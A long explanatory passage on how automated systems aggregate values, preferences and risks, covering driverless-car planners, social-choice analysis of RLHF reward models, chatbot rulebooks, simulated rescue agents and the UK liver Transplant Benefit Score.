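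In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry issued rules for automated driving. For unavoidable accidents, one rule forbids any distinction by personal features such as age or sex, and forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable.

These two statements look contradictory, since a program that reduces injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid several. The commission explains them through ex ante reasoning. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be, and the program can be acceptable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Offsetting, by contrast, means deciding in a particular emergency that specific people should die to save others.

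This distinction is probably not enough to settle the question. The aviation law was also a general rule, passed before anyone knew who would be on the plane, and it might have lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack. The court still considered the people who would be on board when the minister gave the order. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian whom a driverless car hits to spare five others has much the same complaint as the passengers. Programming cars to brake earlier or keep a greater distance avoids this problem because it makes emergencies rarer without selecting anyone to be harmed.

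Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life priority over other interests. When lives are at risk on either side, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify whether the system may consider the number of lives at risk on each side.

Engineers have tried to handle these questions as part of ordinary driving. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich designed a trajectory planner, the software that chooses a car's path over the next few seconds. It generates many possible paths and estimates each road user's risk on each by multiplying the probability of a collision by the likely harm. It scores the paths by combining the total risk, the inequality between people's risks and a term for whoever fares worst.

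A simplified example shows why the combination matters. Suppose a car can either pass close to a cyclist or leave more room by moving towards oncoming traffic. The risks are in arbitrary units.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 6 | 3 |
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |
| Difference between them | 5 | 2 |
| Highest risk | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of the last three rows | 18 | 15 |

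The lower score is better. A planner that uses only the total picks the close pass, while one that gives the three terms equal weight picks the wide pass. If the total counts five times as much as each of the other terms, the close pass scores 46 and the wide pass 47, so the planner picks the close pass again. The score therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose, and a passenger and a regulator may want different ones.

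In a 2023 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the Munich group added terms for responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk, and reported tests in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The group released the code and planned to try it on the road in a research vehicle. Simulations like these can show how a planner distributes the risks it estimates, but not how closely those estimates match real injuries.

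A planner that scores one path at a time also can't account for the risk a person has already borne. A cyclist who rides on busy roads every day may meet ten thousand cars a year, each of which keeps her risk below the limit. If each encounter carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death, her risk for the year is about one in a thousand. To limit her yearly risk, a designer would have to consider all her encounters together.

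## Where machines aggregate values, preferences and probabilities

The Munich planner combines risks to different road users using weights that its designers chose openly. Many other systems also combine people's interests, but their weights are harder to find because nobody wrote them down. Baum and Slavkovik's model helps to locate these weights by dividing a machine's decision into stages and distinguishing aggregation over values, over people's choices and over uncertainty.

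### Evaluation, assessment and decision

In the evaluation stage, the machine picks out the morally relevant features of each option and rates the option on them. In the assessment stage, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible ones. Nozick's side constraints belong to this stage. Assessment adds little in a simple utilitarian program, because only the option with the highest score is permissible. In the decision stage, the machine chooses among the permissible options and may now consider cost or convenience.

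Baum and Slavkovik's example is a program that moderates social media. A news post about chemical weapons contains "Napalm Girl", a famous photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War, and the program can remove the post or leave it up.

| | Remove the post | Leave it up |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | favourable | unfavourable |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | favourable |
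| It is an important historical document | unfavourable | favourable |

The same facts in the table lead to different decisions under different rules. Removing the post has one favourable feature and leaving it up has two. If an option needs at least two favourable features to be permissible, the program must leave the post up. If a single unfavourable feature vetoes an option, both options are impermissible, and the program needs a fallback such as asking a person. A designer could instead rank the values, in which case the program would remove the post if child protection came first and keep it if history did.

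Value aggregation covers combining such features and also combining the welfare of different people. Baum and Slavkovik set some conditions for it that they consider minimal and widely accepted. One is that adding something morally good to a list must raise the list's overall value. This is reasonable for a list of features, but it excludes some of the rules philosophers propose for combining people's welfare. If someone with a welfare of 1 joins someone with a welfare of 5, the minimum falls from 5 to 1 and the average from 5 to 3, even though both lives are good. A designer who applied the condition to people would therefore rule out maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, without comparing it with other rules.

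Uncertainty aggregation takes an option's value under each possible state of the world and each moral view the designer takes seriously, weights those values by probability, and adds them up. Suppose that removing the post scores 0 and that the audience has an 80% chance of being adults and a 20% chance of being children. Under a moral view that stresses harm, leaving the post up scores −1 for adults and −6 for children, or −2 on average. Under a view that stresses historical memory, it scores 4 and 2, or 3.6 on average. If the program gives the two views equal probability, leaving the post up scores 0.8 overall, which is higher than the score for removing it, so the program leaves it up.

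But the two views' scores have no common unit. If the first view's scores were twice as large, the result would be −0.2 and the program would remove the post. The same problem arose when the numbers stood for different people's welfare. A designer who refuses to add across people can therefore still end up adding across moral theories, with no better way to compare their units.

### Whether pooling judgments avoids the moral question

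The remaining kind is preference aggregation, which Baum and Slavkovik call choice aggregation. It combines many people's judgments about what should be done. It appeals to AI developers because it seems to spare them from taking sides in moral philosophy. If people disagree about what matters, developers can collect their judgments and build what people collectively want. Baum and Slavkovik reply that developers still face the moral question, but in a different place, where it is often harder to see.

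For example, if 60 out of 100 people rank three possible chatbot answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival by 60 to 40. A rule that counts majority victories picks A. The Borda count instead gives an answer one point each time somebody ranks it above a rival. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins. Both rules give everybody an equal say, but the designer still has to decide whether majority support matters more than being acceptable to everyone.

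Training real models seems to involve the same kind of choice. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues in which a model's behaviour changed depending on the mix of people who judged its answers, the rating scale they used and how disagreement was handled.

Designers also have to decide whose views to include. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* describes a driverless car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers, which gives no say to people outside the car who breathe its exhaust. Designers can't leave the public to decide who should be included, because someone must first choose who votes on that question. In many countries, for example, women got the vote only when men voted to give it to them.

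The thesis is right, but moving a moral question can be an improvement. People have some claim to a say in decisions that affect them, and a fair vote respects that claim better than a programmer's private opinion. Where people largely agree, most voting rules give the same answer, so the choice of rule matters less.

Adding up votes is also different from adding up harms. If all 100 people think that rescuers should free Jones from the transmitter room however many viewers miss the football, any sensible voting rule will produce that verdict. Each person has already done the moral weighing before voting. But some may vote simply as football fans. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), the comparisons that developers collect don't let people separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public, so the pooled result mixes the two.

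### From many raters to one reward

Developers mostly pool judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these picks. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

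The usual formula for the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of about 1.39 predicts one of 80% to 20%. The formula suits a single judge who sometimes makes mistakes, so when raters really disagree, it treats their disagreement as error. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the resulting scores as the preferences of a "mythical" user.

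Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank answers by the Borda count. Training adjusts an answer's score until the average win rate the model predicts for it matches its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by actual win rate. In the example above, B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, A 60% and C 20%, so the Borda order is B, A, C.

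The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens when these conditions fail. Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters, so fitting one comparison can worsen the fit to another. Simple models of this kind may give one answer a higher score even when every rater prefers the other. Some developers also replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This turns the Borda count into the rule that counts majority victories, and A would win in the example.

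Borda also has well-known flaws. Suppose the pool contains three near-copies of A, and raters are evenly split between any two versions of it. The original A now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A comes out ahead although no rater has changed their mind. A chatbot can easily produce such near-copies by paraphrasing itself. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but a designer then has to decide when two answers count as close.

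Raters can also gain by lying. If the sixty who prefer A falsely ranked B last, A would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists such manipulation and the erasure of minorities among the failures that voting theory predicts for RLHF.

### How a strong objection disappears

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 of 100 students lose 1 unit of welfare from reading about it and the other 20 gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grant raises total welfare by 920, but the students vote 80 to 20 against it. A reward model trained on those votes scores the answer that omits the grant 1.39 higher than the one that mentions it. The gap would be the same if each of the 20 gained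 5,000 units, because a comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how strongly.

Training the chatbot then magnifies the gap. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the chatbot originally mentioned the grant half the time, it will mention it 20% of the time with β at 1, which matches the low-income students' share of the votes. With β at 5, it will mention the grant about once in a thousand conversations, so those students will have almost no influence.

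A utilitarian sum would have helped these students because it would have counted the size of their loss, which this calculation leaves out. Critics of aggregation have a different worry, that many small gains will outweigh one person's serious loss. But ignoring how strong preferences are can also protect people. If a few raters intensely objected to harmless answers that everyone else liked, a sum of preference strengths might let those few decide for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

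Choices can still reveal a little about how strongly people prefer an answer, because people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. Suppose sixty people value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while another forty value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A beats B by 60 to 40. If each person instead follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in value multiplied by 10, the sixty pick A only about 73% of the time and the forty almost never do, so A gets about 44 of the 100 votes and loses.

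Gölz and colleagues measured how much this helps. They define a method's distortion as the best attainable average utility divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. When each rater makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about k/2, where k is the multiplier (10 above). With k at 10, every method achieves at most about a fifth of the best attainable average for some population. RLHF's distortion is at least about k when k is large. It can grow exponentially with k, or without limit, if the chatbot must also stay close to its earlier behaviour.

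A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the lowest distortion possible. It trains a chatbot to do as well as it can in comparisons against any rival chatbot, without first scoring each answer. But a better worst case doesn't mean a better result for every population. If the 100 people in the example always pick the answer they prefer, Nash learning chooses A, for a total welfare of 60, while the Borda count chooses B, for 94.

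Distortion is also a utilitarian measure, because it compares averages. A method with no distortion could still take 60 units from one person to give 1 unit each to a hundred others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines who gains and who loses when RLHF misses the utilitarian optimum. It describes each person by the weights they give to the system's effects. Suppose the utilitarian system scores 0.2 lower on brevity and 0.3 higher on caution than the RLHF system. Someone who gives brevity a weight of 1 and caution a weight of 2 is worse off under RLHF by 0.4, while someone with those weights reversed is better off by 0.1.

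Developers could learn more by asking each rater more questions. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every rater with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but someone who gives priority to the worse off prefers the first answer. One comparison per rater isn't enough to distinguish the two answers, because an indifferent population and one evenly split between strong preferences both vote 50–50. Under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough. The time people take to answer may also indicate how much they care.

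*MixDPO* (2026) observes that even methods designed for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026) found that these methods had not yet reached widely available models.

### Training for the worst-served group

An earlier attempt to protect minorities, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), applied maximin to groups of raters. The paper began by showing how badly a single reward model can serve a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, worse than chance, while accuracy for the first group rose from 67% to 72%.

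Their alternative learns several reward models by assigning each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refitting each model to its raters, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Then, at every step of the chatbot's training, it finds the group the chatbot currently serves worst and adjusts the chatbot to serve that group better.

The resulting maximin chatbot beat an untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's tastes and 60% judged by the other's. A chatbot trained on a single reward model with a ten-to-one majority won 55% and 45%. But the maximin chatbot learned from evenly divided raters, so a fairer comparison is a chatbot trained on a single reward model with an even mix, which won 56% and 52%. The maximin chatbot still did better for both groups, but by smaller margins.

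Later work found two weaknesses in this approach. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that weighted sums are the only rules that always pick the same policy for every set of rewards consistent with the raters' choices. Comparisons show how much higher a group's reward is for one answer than for another, but not how high either reward is. Suppose one group's rewards for answers X and Y are 4 and 1, and another group's are 0 and 2. Maximin picks Y, because the lowest reward is 1 for Y and 0 for X. Now add 5 to both of the second group's rewards, which fits the same comparisons. Maximin then picks X, because the lowest reward is now 4 for X and still 1 for Y. The sum is higher for X in both cases. Applying maximin requires knowing which group is worse off, and comparisons between answers don't contain that information.

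The other weakness is that some groups are harder to please than others. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) criticises a related method that minimises the largest training loss of any group, where the loss measures how badly the model fits the group's preferences. Suppose one group's loss is 0.65 and could fall to 0.6 at best, while another's is 0.6 and could fall to 0.2. The method prioritises the first group, although the second has far more to gain. The paper's own approach compares each group's result with the best that group could have had.

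Both versions protect groups, but an individual whose tastes differ from her group's can still lose out. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) goes further by giving each rater a separate reward function, built by mixing a few shared functions in different proportions. Some of these raters then serve as a simulated jury. The design keeps individuals' preferences separate until the jury votes, but it still needs a voting rule.

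Some choices don't require pooling people's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. A chatbot trained on the average will be direct with everybody, though it could easily give each user the style they want. Baum and Slavkovik similarly suggest that someone who objects to nudity should be able to set their own phone to block it. But personal settings can reinforce people's existing views, and they don't help when a choice affects others, such as how fast a car should go past a school.

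### Weights, floors and lists of losers

Designers who do measure welfare can also limit summing by giving extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarians do. This addresses the objection that a sum ignores distribution, though enough small gains can still outweigh any loss. The weighting also needs a meaningful zero, which reward scores learned from comparisons don't have, so taking the square roots of those scores isn't enough to make the result prioritarian.

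A floor rule excludes any option that leaves somebody below a set level, then ranks the rest by their totals. In the example with 101 people, option A left one person at 40, so a floor of 60 excludes it. Option C, which gives everyone 0.3, then beats doing nothing. If there is also an option D, which gives 100 people 50 units each and the last person nothing, the rule selects D. A floor therefore protects individuals but, unlike maximin, still counts large gains.

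The protection depends on where the floor is. With a floor of 39, A is allowed again and beats C. With a floor of 60, the rule allows a person to fall from 100 to 61 so that others can make trivial gains. If someone is already below the floor and no option can lift her above it, the rule rules out every option, including the one that helps her most.

Reporting outcomes person by person addresses the complaint that totals conceal harm. The calculation in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* could produce such a report for an RLHF system if developers know each person's preferences, which may require collecting otherwise unnecessary personal data. Person-by-person reporting can also take a lot of computing. In the framework of Kanwal and colleagues, the size of a moral model is the number of entities plus the number of links between them. A thousand people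 who all affect one another require 500,500 items, while ten groups require 55.

A simpler option is to report how far people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of possible scores for each answer. If the range is wide, the average may hide a conflict, although the range doesn't show who is on each side.

They tested the idea on data from raters who had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A model that ranked answers by the low end of their ranges did so for 13%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the low end resembles maximin, because a high score by one standard can't offset a very low score by another.

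### Prohibitions and priorities

A program that uses a lexical ordering compares options on the most important value first and considers the next value only if there is a tie, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. If preventing deaths comes first, no number of prevented headaches can outweigh a life, which answers the complaint that trivial benefits could add up to do so.

If a program considers headaches only when options tie on risk, and it estimates risks to eight decimal places, headaches will almost never count. The program would forbid driving to the chemist for aspirin. A designer might treat risks as tied when they differ by less than one in a million, but this can produce circular choices. Suppose three options carry risks of 1, 1.9 and 2.8 in a million, and the riskier ones are more convenient. The second option ties with the first on risk and wins on convenience.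 The third beats the second in the same way, but the first beats the third on risk.

Fixed prohibitions answer Nozick's objection that nobody may use one person for the benefit of others. They also prevent whatever good the forbidden acts would have done. The two best-known public rulebooks for chatbots include them.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to weigh many considerations, such as privacy, people's autonomy, the welfare of animals and the benefits of innovation, without ranking them in a fixed order. In judging a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible it is and how many people it would affect. The constitution also suggests imagining that a thousand users sent the same message, so that Claude treats its reply as a policy for all of them. It says some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even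 if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

A few hard constraints are exempt from this weighing. For example, Claude must never help anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties or produce sexual material involving children, however good the argument seems. These are side constraints in Nozick's sense, and Claude can always obey all of them at once by refusing.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which has since been revised, ranked instructions mainly by who gave them. OpenAI's rules ranked above those of developers and users, and nobody could override the rules at the top. OpenAI also instructed models to consider the benefit of humanity when interpreting instructions, but not to pursue it directly unless asked. A model that followed this rule would not act as a utilitarian on its own initiative, even if it could calculate the total benefit correctly.

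Neither document specifies how many mild harms equal one severe harm. Where their prohibitions don't apply, both leave that judgment to the model, so the answer depends on its training.

### Rescue agents on a grid

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, built several of these designs and tested them in 1,000 simulated rescues. Each map was a grid of 400 squares with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigned the agent one victim to save. The agent could carry two people at a time and had 45 units of time to reach each victim. One rule was to stay out of hazard zones, but only some of the agents followed it.

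The table shows how often each agent saved its assigned victim when crossing a hazard zone took no extra time.

| Agent | How it decides | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | pursues only the assigned victim | 100% |
| Utilitarian | makes detours for others if its score rises | 63% |
| Deontic | pursues only the assigned victim and avoids hazards | 81% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | makes detours but avoids hazards | 51% |
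| Dutiful | avoids hazards and makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned victim | 81% |

The deontic agent differs from the amoral agent only in its rule against hazards, which prevented it from rescuing 19% of its assigned victims. When each step into a hazard zone took five extra units of time, the deontic agent still saved 81% of its assigned victims, but the amoral agent's rate fell to 73%. The same rule can therefore reduce the total number of rescues in one setting and be a good rule of thumb in another.

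The dutiful agent's extra condition raised the average number of victims saved. With no time penalty, the agent saved 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. It also kept its commitment to the assigned victim far more often.

This is weak evidence against adding up welfare, because the utilitarian agent was short-sighted. It gave 100 points for each victim rescued and 50 for each one on board, and subtracted 100 for each death as well as points for time and hazards. It compared its present score with its score just after picking up the extra victim, so it didn't count the assigned victim's death if the detour caused that death later. A utilitarian agent that looked ahead to the end of the mission could copy any route the dutiful agent took, so by its own score it would never do worse.

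The simulation also leaves out the hardest cases, since no agent ever has to hurt one victim to save the others. Entering a hazard zone breaks a rule but harms nobody else. But the assigned victim has something like a special claim. An agent that looked ahead and counted everyone equally would abandon that person whenever it could save two others instead, while the dutiful agent would not.

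## The British liver allocation score

The rescue agents chose between simulated victims, but since March 2018 a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has helped choose between real patients who need a liver transplant in the UK. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the official description of the system, gives its aims as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. There are not enough livers for everyone. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that about 700 people were on the list in 2023 and that 69 had died waiting the year before.

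### Need, survival and benefit

When a liver becomes available, a computer scores the patients who could receive it. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), the inputs include 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, such as both people's ages, the patient's blood test results and the type of liver disease.

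Two statistical models use these facts. One, called M1, predicts how long the patient would live without a transplant. The other, M2, predicts how long the patient would live with this particular liver. Both stop counting after five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) gives the formula, which is a subtraction:

score = M2 − M1

The unit is days. A patient with an even chance of dying at once or surviving all five years would have a predicted survival of about 913 days, half of the 1,826 in the window. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

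According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered two other aims. Allocation by need gives the liver to whoever is likely to die soonest without it, and most national schemes work this way. Allocation by what doctors call utility gives it to whoever is expected to live longest after the operation. This is narrower than a philosopher's utility because it ignores how long the patient would have lived anyway. Three invented patients show how the aims differ.

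| | Days without a transplant | Days with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Patient 2 | 400 | 1,650 | 1,250 |
| Patient 3 | 900 | 1,750 | 850 |

Need favours Patient 1, survival after transplant favours Patient 3, and the British score favours Patient 2.

The score is used to allocate only some donated livers. About half come from people who died after a brain injury, and these go through the national scheme. When a donor died because the heart stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the recipient. Some patients with rarer conditions also bypass the score. The computer randomly sets aside for them about one in ten of the livers that reach the scheme's non-emergency stage, and ranks these patients by how long they have waited.

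### Equal illness, unequal scores

In 2024, researchers published a modelling study of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. They took each patient's age and blood results from the records and used representative synthetic data for the remaining inputs. Their results therefore show how the formula scores different patients, not who received a liver. The table gives the median for each age group.

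| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

UKELD is a British measure of how severe liver disease is, and patients normally need a score of at least 49 to join the list. The two groups were equally ill by this measure and by those that the United States and a group of European countries use.

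Nearly all of the gap comes from the prediction without a transplant, where the two groups differ by 598 days, compared with only 26 on the next line. The two groups' scores barely overlap. Three quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, while three quarters of the younger ones scored below 1,095. Some older patients could score high enough to probably get an offer before they were ill enough to join the list, whereas many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high.

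Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, computer scientists and critics of predictive algorithms, quote Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* Trivedi told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The modelling study supports the weaker claim that younger patients have to be much sicker to get the same priority.

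In NHS Blood and Transplant's 2020 analysis, a patient's age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the waiting list but not of survival after a transplant. One likely reason is that doctors list older people only if they are fit enough for major surgery, so those who get a transplant do almost as well as younger recipients.

Older patients may be in more danger while they wait. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), 28 of 394 registered patients aged 60 or over (about 7%) died or became too ill for surgery in the scheme's first year, compared with 12 of 376 aged 17 to 49 (about 3%). These numbers are small, but if the difference is real, an older patient needs a transplant more urgently than a younger one with the same UKELD, and a formula that ignored age would underestimate the older patient's risk.

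It is much harder to know whether the difference is as large as 598 days. Most patients leave the list within two years, usually because they get a transplant, so nobody observes how long they would have lived without one. Short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may also make the predicted benefits inaccurate, according to the modelling study.

### What happens after year five

Because the window closes five years after the transplant, a patient who dies the day after it closes counts the same as one who lives another forty years. This would be true even if every prediction were perfect.

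Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old match the median predictions for their age groups. Within the window, the 30-year-old gains 1,573 − 861 = 712 days from a transplant and the 65-year-old gains 1,599 − 263 = 1,336 days. Now suppose that the 30-year-old would actually live another 30 years with the transplant and about 2.4 without it, and the 65-year-old another 12 years with it and about 0.7 without it. Their lifetime gains would be about 27.6 and 11.3 years. The score therefore favors the older patient by almost two to one, even though the younger one would gain more than twice as many years of life.

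The five-year window also disadvantages a young patient who would survive almost five years without a transplant and then die. Her score is close to zero, even if a new liver would give her a normal lifespan.

*Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates the benefit over a longer period by comparing people who had transplants with people who did not. Patients aged 30 to 49 gained 6.43 years on average and those aged 50 to 69 gained 6.30, so the older group's large advantage disappears. Patients aged 18 to 29 gained only 4.93 years, because they also lived longest without a transplant, and those over 70 gained 3.67. A longer window would therefore help many younger patients without always putting the youngest first. The two groups in the comparison may have differed in ways other than the operation.

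One reason to keep the window short is that estimates for later years are less reliable. NHS Blood and Transplant found so few deaths on the list after the second year that its statisticians doubted the estimates for years three to five. A thirty-year forecast would depend even more on assumptions. But leaving out the later decades is also an assumption, because it values them at zero. For a 30-year-old, that is almost certainly less accurate than a rough estimate.

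### The cancer patients' starting point

By 2019, the scheme's monitoring committee had also noticed that patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, were getting few offers. They made up 21% of the list in 2018–19 but received 12% of the transplants.

The models predict survival by starting from a reference patient and adjusting for how each real patient differs. For cancer patients, the reference was a 57-year-old man who joined the list in 2009 with one tumour 2.6 cm across. Survival varied between registration years without a clear pattern, so choosing a different reference year could raise or lower the scores of all cancer patients together. The statisticians simulated ten combinations of reference year and patient data, and cancer patients came first for between 2% and 24% of the livers.

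They then replaced the waiting-list curves with simulated ones based on published survival rates. The table compares the formula in use at the time with the one they finally recommended. Both simulations cover the same 1,194 registrations.

| | Existing formula | Recommended formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the list or removals because of worsening illness | 49 | 48 |
| Livers for which a cancer patient came first | 5% | 15% |
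| Life-years | 4,086 | 3,886 |

The scheme was meant to increase life-years, but the working group accepted about 5% fewer so that cancer patients would get a larger share. It had also rejected four of the ten earlier versions because they gave cancer patients too little priority, even though those four had the highest life-year totals of all the versions it tested.

The repair made things worse for younger patients, because cancer patients tend to be older. People aged 60 or over were a third of the list and had received 38% of transplants. Under the recommended formula they would receive 45%, while the share for patients aged 17 to 49 would fall from 28% to 24%.

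The transplant service updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it made a smaller correction, setting to zero the factor for whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records both changes. It also reports that in September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change that affected which liver patients appeared as named candidates. Staff removed the change eight days later.

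### The case for the scheme

The scheme's defenders have evidence that it saved lives. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared allocating livers by M1 alone, by M2 alone, and by the difference, using patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They found that the difference gave the best results for deaths on the list and total life-years. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* likewise reports that a benefit model reduced deaths and maximised life-years in simulation.

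In the scheme's first two years, mortality on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not get worse. The researchers who modelled the age gap also acknowledge that waiting-list mortality evened out across the age range after the scheme came in, which is relevant to the concern that the old system was failing older patients.

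These figures can't isolate the effect of the score, because the scheme also replaced regional offering with a national list. Under the old system, centres received livers and chose among their own patients according to need. Later results are less clear. In the NHS Blood and Transplant review of October 2025, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The later years include the pandemic, when several centres closed for a time.

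The published dispute began in *The Lancet* in March 2023. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis for allocation decisions. Transplant specialists in Leeds and London replied in July in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), and Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023) answered them in the same issue under the same title. Defenders of the score say that younger people with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may explain some low scores among cancer patients, but the 2024 age gap appeared in patients with chronic liver disease.

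### Was adding to blame?

The score adds up days within each patient's life but not across patients. Since a whole liver goes to one person, the option with the largest total gain is also the one with the largest individual gain. Scanlon's pairwise comparison would therefore choose the same patient as the utilitarian rule if it measured claims by the same five-year figures, so using it instead would not have helped the 30-year-old.

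The calculation left out her later decades, which were most of what she lost, so nothing had to outweigh them. With the invented lifetime figures, she would have been offered the liver under both the sum and pairwise comparison.

Maximin would not settle the matter either. If the worst-off patient is the one with the least time left, it favours the 65-year-old, who has 263 days. If we judge by whole lives, as Parfit thought we should, it favours the 30-year-old, who would otherwise die at about 32.

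The score also doesn't account for how patients feel while they wait. A day of exhaustion on the list counts as much as a day in good health, so a patient who survives two miserable years without a transplant appears to need it less. Waiting time doesn't count for most patients because, according to the British Liver Trust, research shows that using it would not serve any of the three aims. A young patient can therefore come second for one liver after another. Each decision may be defensible when we compare her with the patient who received that liver, but nobody considers the combined effect of these decisions on her.

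Officials do add across people when they choose between schemes, because they compare total deaths and total life-years. Some of the harm to younger patients may have been outweighed in that comparison. If older patients do die sooner on the list, preventing those deaths could require younger patients to wait longer. Most critics of aggregation would accept that trade, because an older patient who would die without the liver has a stronger complaint than a younger one who would survive until the next, and the trade doesn't set many trivial gains against one grave loss.

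The totals also hid a growing gap in waiting times between younger and older patients, even if they accurately showed lower overall mortality. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than those over 60, and by 2023 the gap was 156 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude more broadly that institutions should in many cases stop using predictions to make decisions about people. The liver case does not support so broad a conclusion, because allocation by need also depends on predicting who will die soonest, and the main ways to avoid prediction are a lottery and a queue. In the survey by Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues, about 92% of the UK adults who considered a purely medical prediction thought it acceptable to lower a patient's priority because of it. They were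 not asked about a formula that stops counting after five years.

### The review and the new scheme

The transplant service consulted patients and clinicians on the scheme in 2025. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities asked the service to have the calculation peer reviewed and share it openly, to reconsider the weight given to age, and to take quality of life into account. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties.

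The review committee's draft report proposed replacing the benefit calculation with one based on need. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response of 29 September 2025, describes the main recommendations:

- Age should not be used as an unadjusted variable.
- The measure of need should go beyond UKELD and include quality of life.
- Patients with certain diagnoses should get standard extra points, known as exception points.
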